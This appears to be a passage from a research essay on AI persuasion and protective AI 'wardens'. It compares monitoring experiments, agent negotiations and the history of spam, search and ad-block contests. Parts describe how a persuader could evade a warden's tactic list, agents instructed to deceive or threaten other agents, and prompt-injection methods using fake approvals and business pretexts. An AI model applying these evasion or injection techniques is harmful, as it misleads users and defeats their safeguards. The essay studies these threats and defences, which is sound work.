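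These results may not carry over to people. Human judges were almost equally accurate whether they saw debates between two copies of Claude 2.1 or two copies of GPT-3.5, although AI judges had rated the two models far apart. Later studies with AI judges don't show whether a stronger debater leads the judge to a wrong answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) varied the strength of judges and debaters but not the difference between the two debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) matched different models against each other, but on subjective questions, so it couldn't test this.

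No published experiment appears to have let one of two opposing AI persuaders say more than the other and then checked whether people decided correctly. In the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant talked to only one persuader at a time. Researchers could test the effect of unequal persuasion without much difficulty by giving one debater 300 words per turn and the other 100, and switching which of them defends the right answer. If the debater with more words won 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 200 debates with different judges would usually be enough to detect the advantage.

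## Experiments in which one AI persuades and another protects

A protective AI can watch its user's conversation with another AI and warn her when something looks wrong, whereas in a debate both AIs argue for an answer. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this on 120 people, each of whom made four decisions after talking to an AI adviser. The adviser honestly tried to help in two of the decisions and had a hidden goal in the other two.

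One group of participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stayed silent or sent the user a short private note. It couldn't block anything, and the user could ignore its notes. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

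| Decision | What the persuading AI wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to buy | a worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Which folders to open to a coding assistant | the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which strategy to present to a board | a bold plan that looked worse on the data | 38 points |
| Which of two candidates to hire | the weaker candidate | 19 points (could be due to chance) |

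The warden also made honest advisers less successful, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as suspicious, which reinforced some users' existing desire to avoid the worst outcome. The harm was less clear when the coding assistant asked for access it really needed, because users typically offered it specific files instead of refusing outright.

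The value of such a warden depends on how many advisers have hidden goals. If losing a good decision is as bad as making a bad one, the warden does more good than harm when more than about one adviser in five has a hidden goal, since 0.2 × 35 roughly equals 0.8 × 8.6. Everyone in the study had an adviser, so it can't show whether people with a warden did better than they would have done alone.

### Weak protectors against strong persuaders

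Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. The conversations covered 14 situations, including one in which a sales representative pushed a charity to buy a premium plan it didn't need. In the main comparison, all the models in a conversation came from one developer's model family, and the strongest played the persuader while the weakest played the user.

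| Warden | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the user's model | 13.5% |
| Of middling strength | 12.8% |
| As strong as the persuader | 10.8% |

In this experiment the weakest wardens gave most of the protection that the strongest did, although Kulveit expected a cheap AI to lose to a lavishly funded one. Perhaps recognising pressure takes less ability than applying it. False alarms did more harm than in the human study, lowering honest agents' success by 14.8 points. By the same calculation, the warden would be worth having only if at least about two in five agents were dishonest.

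Simulated users do not reliably predict how real users behave. They were harder to manipulate than people, and they followed the warden's warnings about dishonest advisers more closely. By contrast, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggests that a game in which one AI tries to get money from another may exaggerate how easily people give in.

### What a warning has to say

In the simulations, explaining the suspected manipulation reduced the persuader's success by 23 points more than just announcing a risk. Two other experiments tested warnings on people.

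In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. For example, it favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than one nearby. In one version, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reflect. This reduced the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a reply to the dog before continuing didn't clearly help, and neither did teaching them about the tactics beforehand.

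The dog's barking changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message, although they could at any time. Some users may have just become more cautious when the dog barked, in which case they would be no better at spotting later manipulation without it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect among 488 people who asked an AI for advice. People moved 78% less toward the AI's harmful goal when the interface highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and showed what the AI might be trying to achieve. But the interface took this information from the persuading AI's plan, which no seller would hand over. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, their AI classifier hardly agreed with human readers, who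 agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a homeowner could expect.

### A persuader that knows it has an opponent

In the warden experiments, the persuading AI's instructions didn't mention the warden. A real seller would soon learn that many customers had one, and could test its pitches against the model it runs on.

The warden's instructions were to look for false urgency, claims of authority, guilt and growing pressure. A persuader given this list could avoid all four tactics and calmly present accurate facts that favour one side. It might lose little persuasiveness by doing so, because concentrating on facts was the most persuasive strategy in earlier experiments. It could also truthfully tell the user that the warden raises false alarms.

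Knowing about the warden might also improve the persuader's behaviour. In the theory of filtering, a seller that knows a filter's standard of evidence supplies better evidence to meet it. The experiments so far can't show which effect is larger. That would require letting the persuader adapt over many rounds against a fixed warden, and then letting the warden adapt too.

### When the protective AI makes the decision

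A homeowner may also let her AI decide for her, within a budget. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with this authority. One agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as it could. The other, the requester, had up to ten turns to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, and each played against every other in both roles.

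With this design, researchers can tell whether a holder gave money away because the requester was persuasive or because the holder was generous. If a holder gives away $60 in one game, either explanation is possible. But if it gives about $60 to every requester, while other holders give the same requesters nothing, the holder's generosity explains the result.

The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the requester's explained 2%. About 3% came from particular pairings, and most of the rest was variation between games with the same two agents. The average share given away varied by 84 percentage points across holders and 25 points across requesters.

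A few extreme agents account for much of this gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, while two other agents, which the researchers had trained to persuade, gave away unusually large amounts as holders. Without these five, the choice of holder explained 22% of the variation and the choice of requester 4%. The 4% means only that these requesters differed little in how much they could raise, not that persuasive skill is useless.

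Most of the difference between holders appeared at the start of the game. Holders that usually refused the first request lost little overall. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. Refusal rates from twenty games per agent predicted fairly well which agents would lose most in their other games. A consumer organisation could run a similar test on shopping agents before recommending one.

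After Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals, the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. Training an assistant to sell could therefore make it much worse at buying, and standard tests for harmful requests wouldn't detect the problem.

They also trained two versions of another small model, one on the transcripts of successful holders and one on the transcripts of successful requesters. The table shows the share of the money that changed hands in contests between these versions.

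| | Untrained holder | Holder trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Requester trained to persuade | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The untrained holder already gave away so much that a better requester had little left to gain. Against a wider set of holders, though, the trained requester raised its share from 43.6% to 68.0%, but it got almost nothing from the holder trained to refuse.

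The game makes refusal look better than it would be in real life, because a holder that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The requester had nothing to offer in return and no evidence to show.

### Firmness and missed agreements

When both sides would gain from an agreement, refusing leaves both worse off. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents arrange a meeting for their users. When one agent negotiated fairly, it got its user's preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. The researchers then told it to persuade, deceive or threaten the other agent.

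| Instruction | Got the preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Threaten | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The missed meetings usually happened when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered a compromise time instead of giving in. The persuader held out for its preferred time, so neither user got a meeting. Persuasion therefore barely changed the persuader's average result. The runs with threats allowed eight turns instead of twelve, which may have increased the share of runs that ended without an agreement.

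Deception worked better because the other agent didn't recognise it as pressure. The same study tested AI reviewers that had to approve or reject flawed proposals. Telling the proposing agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for threats. Part of each increase came from giving the reviewer more chances to approve. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the threat 80% of the time and usually said it had no bearing on their decision. They had more trouble with false claims, so a protective AI that resists pressure well may still be easy to deceive. Even agents told to persuade honestly made false claims in 57% of these conversations.

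### Unequal buyers and sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than in negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less.

The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did, although the buyer had the money and could walk away. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In the donation game, the agent with the money mattered far more. The results may differ because the sellers had something the buyers wanted, and only the sellers knew what it had cost. Some weaker buyers also revealed their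 budgets and then paid more than the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents of unequal strength trade the belongings of 69 employees. Claude agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated without consulting them again. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

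The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with stronger agents did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If customers can't tell that their agents are losing, they have little reason to switch to better ones. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

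A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models over supply contracts. The strongest models found contracts worth more to the two sides combined. They never accepted a loss-making contract, whereas the weakest did in 19% of negotiations. But the split of the gains depended more on which company made the models. When both sides used OpenAI's models, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average, compared with 70% when both used Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against other companies' models. So a homeowner who buys the most capable AI could still end up with a poor bargainer.

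### Protection from true claims

In the warden experiments, the advisers that applied pressure always pushed a bad option, but in practice an AI that pushes hard can be right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) examines what a warning does when the AI is right. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, instructed to persuade without making anything up, argued for the view that most academic economists hold.

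Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political activity of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund. These facts were all true, but each group saw only the ones likely to make it suspicious.

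The stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and the milder one by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI.

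These warnings contained no information about whether ChatGPT's claims were correct, and they left more people believing something that most economists reject. A simple measure of resistance to persuasion would still count them as successful protection. A company could use the same method against a homeowner's protective AI. If the AI correctly warned her that a heat pump wouldn't suit her house, the company could point out that the AI's developer had invested in gas.

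Protection informs the user if it weakens bad advice much more than good advice. If it weakens both equally, it only moves her back toward what she would have done without the contest. Suppose 65.4% of homeowners buy a heat pump after the company's pitch, and a warden that reacts only to pressure cuts this to 30.4%, whether or not a heat pump suits the house. The warden then prevents the same share of good purchases as bad ones.

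| Suitable houses out of 100 | Right decisions without a warden | Right decisions with a warden | Right decisions if nobody buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44 | 58 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 56 | 42 | 30 |

Such a warden helps when most houses are unsuitable and does harm when most are suitable. The wardens in the experiment did better than that, partly because some of their notes were about the decision itself. One told a user to stick to an expected-value calculation that the adviser was trying to explain away, and another pointed out that a website project didn't need access to every personal file. The homeowner's AI could do the same by checking the pitch against her house's heat loss.

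Many tests of protection can't separate the two effects. The interface that revealed the persuading AI's plan was tested only against harmful advisers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings in two studies with 3,208 people. The AI in those studies nearly always argued against the participant's first opinion, whether or not that opinion was well founded. *Train Yourself as an LLM* comes closer to separating the effects. Its participants learned how AI models work by playing a model in training. This made them harder to persuade, but they also showed signs of viewing ethical AI recommendations more favourably.

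## Spam, search ranking and ad blocking

Spammers, website owners and advertisers have spent decades trying to get past software that decides what people see. Both sides of these contests have adapted repeatedly, which the experiments with wardens didn't allow.

### Spam

In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its operators. The part of the network they could watch sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy over 26 days, and 28 people tried to buy something. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost about $80 at the time, so the campaign was probably profitable only because the botnet's operators ran it themselves.

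*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise collect about $200 million in revenue worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the harm would be greater if firms didn't invest in filters.

Early filters looked for known addresses and suspicious words. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, explain why both methods were weak. Spammers could get new addresses for almost nothing, and by one estimate there were more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to disguise the word "Viagra". They could also test messages on a filter to see what got through. Internet providers reported that some spammers adapted to a changed filter within two hours.

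Spam filters improved when their owners shared information. A spammer has to write to millions of people to make a few sales, so a few complaints can protect everyone else. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single shared blacklist at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. The rest of the listed computers were typically added within an hour and a half.

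Large providers then made it harder to send mail anonymously. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for 2024, when new rules for bulk senders took effect. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion. Spammers can authenticate themselves too, so spam may have fallen by less.

Filters have nearly neutralized spam for most people, since hardly anyone buys what it advertises. But filters also block mail that people asked for. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) signed up 102 new email accounts for messages from American candidates in the 2020 election and collected 318,108 emails. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails to the spam folder and 8.2% of Democrats'. Outlook filtered more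 of the Democrats' emails, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of Republicans', and Yahoo also filtered more of the Democrats', by a smaller margin. These differences don't establish a motive, because the campaigns may have written and sent their emails differently. Still, a voter's choice of email provider greatly affected which side's emails reached the inbox.

Senders can also pressure a filter's owner. The Republican National Committee sued Google over Gmail's filter, and a federal court dismissed the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that Google announced a programme in August 2026 to help political senders reach the inbox. To qualify, they must register their domain and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3%. The newspaper describes this as an easier way around the filter. Cocito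 (2026) disagrees in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, on a campaign software company's website, pointing out that Gmail still checks each sender's reputation and doesn't guarantee a place in the inbox. A company whose AI protects millions of homeowners could face similar pressure from heating manufacturers.

AI may be reopening the contest between spammers and filters. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, describes paid spam filters that worked well until recently and now let through dozens of unwanted pitches a day. A long, well-written email used to be worth a look because writing it took effort. This is one person's experience, but it resembles what happened to job letters on Freelancer.com.

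### Making senders pay

A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have exceeded the revenue from the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign. Such a charge would be hard to collect, because Storm sent its mail from hijacked computers and the bill might have gone to their owners.

Loder and colleagues propose an "attention bond" instead of a tax. A stranger who wants to write to the homeowner must first put down a deposit, and the homeowner sets its size. After reading the message, she keeps the deposit or returns it.

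To see how this differs from a filter or a tax, suppose the deposit is 50p and two strangers want to write to her. One is a company whose pitch would waste 20p of her time but is worth £2 to the company. A perfect filter would block it. With the bond, she reads the pitch, keeps the deposit and is 30p better off, while the company is £1.50 better off. The other is a former customer who wants to warn her about a bad installer. The warning is worth £5 to her but only 30p to the sender, so a 50p tax would stop it. With the bond, the sender can still write if they trust her to return the deposit.

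Senders' trust in the recipient is a weak point, because she gains by keeping every deposit. If she does, people with useful warnings stop writing. Loder and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kraut and others in which charging for email made senders more selective, but recipients didn't take the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

They were probably right not to. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026), a study of inboxes for AI agents, finds that a refundable stake lets an agent rank requests without reading them all. But the stake shows only what the sender is willing to pay, and an attacker who matches it can defeat a fixed priority rule. Persuasion makes this worse. The homeowner can price her time, but if a pitch persuades her to buy the wrong heating system, she may lose thousands of pounds and not yet know it when she decides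 whether 50p was enough.

Some services already charge senders. The messaging app Telegram, for example, lets users set a fee for messages from people outside their contacts (*Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More*). Like any charge, this fee is least likely to deter the senders who expect to earn the most from their messages.

### Search ranking

Unlike recipients of spam, people who search have asked for results, and website owners compete to be what they find. A search engine can't observe a page's quality directly, so it relies on signs such as the words on the page and the links from other sites. Owners can produce many of these signs without improving the page.

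Google's early ranking treated links as recommendations, so site owners began to buy and trade links. Others published masses of thin articles written around popular searches. Google changed its ranking to demote thin articles in 2011 and sites with manipulated links in 2012, and owners adjusted again. They can't see the ranking formula, but they can change a page and see whether it rises in the results.

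This effort doesn't always hurt users. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, show that it can improve the ranking if better sites also gain more from each visitor. Suppose a good site and a bad site compete for the top place, which brings 1,000 visitors, while the second place brings none. If neither pays to improve its position, the search engine puts the good site first 60% of the time. A site can guarantee itself the top place by paying £1,000, unless its rival pays too, in which case the odds return to 60–40.

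| Earnings per visitor | Who pays to optimize | How often the good site comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Good site £3, bad site £1 | the good site | 100% |
| Good site £1, bad site £3 | the bad site | 0% |

In the first row, the good site gains £1,200 by paying, and the bad site could gain at most £600. In the second row, the bad site gains £1,800 and the good site can't afford to respond. Berman and Katona also find that sponsored links can help, because a bad site that can buy an advertisement has less reason to fight for a place in the ordinary results. But the search engine, which owns the filter and sells advertisements to the sites, typically earns less when they spend more on optimization and less on advertisements.

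Product reviews seem closer to the second row, since a site can earn a commission on every sale whether or not it has tested the product. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimized, carried more commission links and showed signs of poorer writing. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used such links, but most of the search results did. Changes to the ranking reduced the problem temporarily.

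The study examined pages rather than purchases, so it can't show how many people bought the wrong thing. People who use a search engine are almost certainly better informed than they would be without one. But the mistakes they make when relying on product reviews probably favour whoever pays the highest commissions.

### Getting into an AI's answer

Website owners now want AI systems to mention them because fewer people click through to their sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Semrush found that 93% of searches in AI modes end without a click. It also reports that SISTRIX, which tracks search rankings, found that the top result's click-through rate fell from 27% to 11% when AI features were present. People who don't click see only what the AI took from a page, and may never notice who wrote it.

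*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) tested ways of rewriting pages so that AI-written answers would give them more space. The best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Adding quotations, statistics and references worked well, but the old trick of repeating keywords did not. When every site added references, sites ranked fifth in ordinary search more than doubled their visibility, while sites ranked first lost about 30%. This could help small sites compete with established ones. But a page with many statistics can still be wrong, and the experiment did not measure accuracy.

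Shopping agents respond to presentation too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, let AI agents shop in a mock online store where the researchers could vary each product's position, price and labels. The agents favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one endorsed by the store. When a second AI made small changes to a product's description to suit these buyers, the product's market share could rise substantially, although the product itself was the same.

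In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies that tried to make people's AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source. The companies had attached the prompts to ordinary-looking buttons that offered to summarise a page. Legitimate businesses are therefore trying this, but the count doesn't measure how often it changes what an assistant recommends.

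### Ad blocking

Unlike a search engine, an ad blocker belongs to the user. It runs in her browser and removes advertisements before she sees them, usually using lists that volunteers maintain. Publishers responded with scripts that detect a blocker and either display a request to turn it off or hide the page. Blockers then began to block those scripts. In August 2016, Facebook changed its pages so that blockers couldn't tell advertisements from friends' posts. Volunteers found a workaround within two days, which Facebook quickly blocked.

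Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, doubt that the contest between ad blockers and websites has to go on forever. Browsers give extensions more power than they give web pages, so a blocker can hide itself from a page's scripts. Consumer law and the industry's own rules also require advertisers to make their advertisements recognisable to people. If a person can recognise an advertisement by its label, software can learn to do so too. They built prototypes that blocked advertisements in this way and escaped detection.

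In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) misled all seven ad detectors they tested by changing images in ways people would barely notice. Publishers have an advantage because they can download the ad blocker and keep adjusting an advertisement until it gets through.

Since 2011, Adblock Plus has by default let through advertisements that meet its rules on size, placement and labelling. Most participants pay nothing, but its owner, eyeo, charges the largest beneficiaries, usually 30% of the extra revenue. The rules spare users the most intrusive advertisements, but they cover how an advertisement looks, not whether it is true. A protective AI funded this way could let an unobtrusive, clearly labelled but misleading pitch through to the homeowner and take a share of the sale.

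Even a blocker that takes no money can harm its users by reducing the revenue of the sites they read. Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2018), in *The Effect of Ad Blocking on Website Traffic and Quality*, compared sites with different shares of visitors who blocked ads between 2013 and 2016. Each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months. At that rate, a site where 20% of visitors used a blocker would lose about 13% of its traffic. The affected sites also published less, which suggests that lost revenue had made them worse. Each user benefits from blocking ads, but the decline in quality affects all visitors, including those who don't block.

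AI systems that read for their users may have a larger effect of this kind. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that AI crawlers fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor they sent back. Cloudflare has since begun blocking such crawlers by default and letting sites charge them. If independent testers of heat pumps can't earn anything from readers or from AIs, the homeowner's AI will have fewer honest reports to find.

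The browser's maker also has power over the blocker. Chrome used to let an extension inspect each request a page made and decide whether to block it. Under Google's newer system, the extension mostly gives Chrome a limited number of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google cited security, privacy and speed, but it also earns most of its money from advertising. By 2025 Chrome had dropped support for the older extensions. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared old and new versions of four blockers and found no significant loss of effectiveness. The fear that Google would cripple ad blockers has not come true so far, although Google still sets the limits on what they can do.

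### What decided these contests

| | Spam | Search | Ad blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | one campaign writes to millions | many sites compete for a few places | a few ad networks serve many sites |
| Shared learning | complaints from some users protect others | the engine compares pages across the web | volunteers' lists protect every user |
| Who pays for the filter | subscribers, employers, or advertisers on free accounts | advertisers | volunteers, donors, some advertisers |
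| What the persuader can learn | whether a test message gets through | its own rank after each change | often the full lists and code |
| Result for users | mostly neutralized, with some wanted mail lost | informed, with errors that favour optimized pages | neutralized, with less free content |

Secrecy seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Ad blockers work even though they publish nearly everything, because the last step happens on the user's own machine and volunteers can respond quickly. Search engines still struggle despite keeping their formulas secret, since every site can observe its own rank. This complicates the idea that a filter should commit to a known standard, which helps only if the easiest way to meet the standard is to supply better evidence. A page may meet a search engine's standard with more links or longer text, without better evidence.

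Sharing what filters learn mattered more. Spam was easy to recognise partly because the same message went to so many people, and a persuading AI that writes a new pitch for every household removes that clue. A provider whose AIs protect thousands of homeowners could look for repeated claims instead of repeated wording. If the company tells owners of both draughty and well-insulated houses that a heat pump is ideal for them, the pattern would show up across households even though no single pitch looked suspicious. The provider would have to read everybody's messages, which some users wouldn't want.

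The effect of who pays for a filter is harder to judge from three cases. Advertisers fund both Google's search engine and many free email accounts, yet spam filtering works much better than the ranking of product reviews. One difference is that a mail provider gains almost nothing from a spammer's success, while a search engine sells advertisements to many of the companies it ranks. A filter's quality may depend on whether its owner earns money from the particular persuaders it judges.

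### Filters that can be argued with

A spammer can disguise an email to get it past a spam filter, but can't make the filter write to the user's bank, because the filter only sorts messages. An AI agent reads the same email to understand and act on it, so the text can change what the agent does next. Attackers exploit this with "prompt injection", which means placing instructions in a web page or email to make an AI do something its user didn't ask for.

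OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could simply give the AI an order, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring such orders, attackers adopted methods that con artists use on people, such as giving a plausible business reason and claiming that somebody has already approved the request. In tests, one such attack from 2025 succeeded half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked it to research the day's emails.

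A separate filter can catch cruder attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to remove planted instructions before the main AI reads a text. On standard tests it cut the attackers' success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while making the AI only about 1% less useful. Wang and colleagues concede that the most sophisticated attacks defeat every existing defence, including theirs. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

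The two accounts are compatible, because the filter in the tests mainly has to detect commands that don't belong to the user's task. A heat pump company's pitch built from true but one-sided facts contains no such commands, so the filter would have nothing to remove.

OpenAI assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the damage. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious requests. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside party, a separate check can block the transfer or ask the user first. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that such a model may not always be feasible or worth its cost. A homeowner with a cheap AI would therefore depend more on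 these external limits.

The limits work well against theft and unauthorised purchases, because they stop actions the user never wanted. They do much less against persuasion. If the pitch wrongly convinces the homeowner's AI that a heat pump suits her house, the AI recommends one without leaking anything or exceeding a spending cap. When it asks her to confirm the order, she has only its recommendation to go by.
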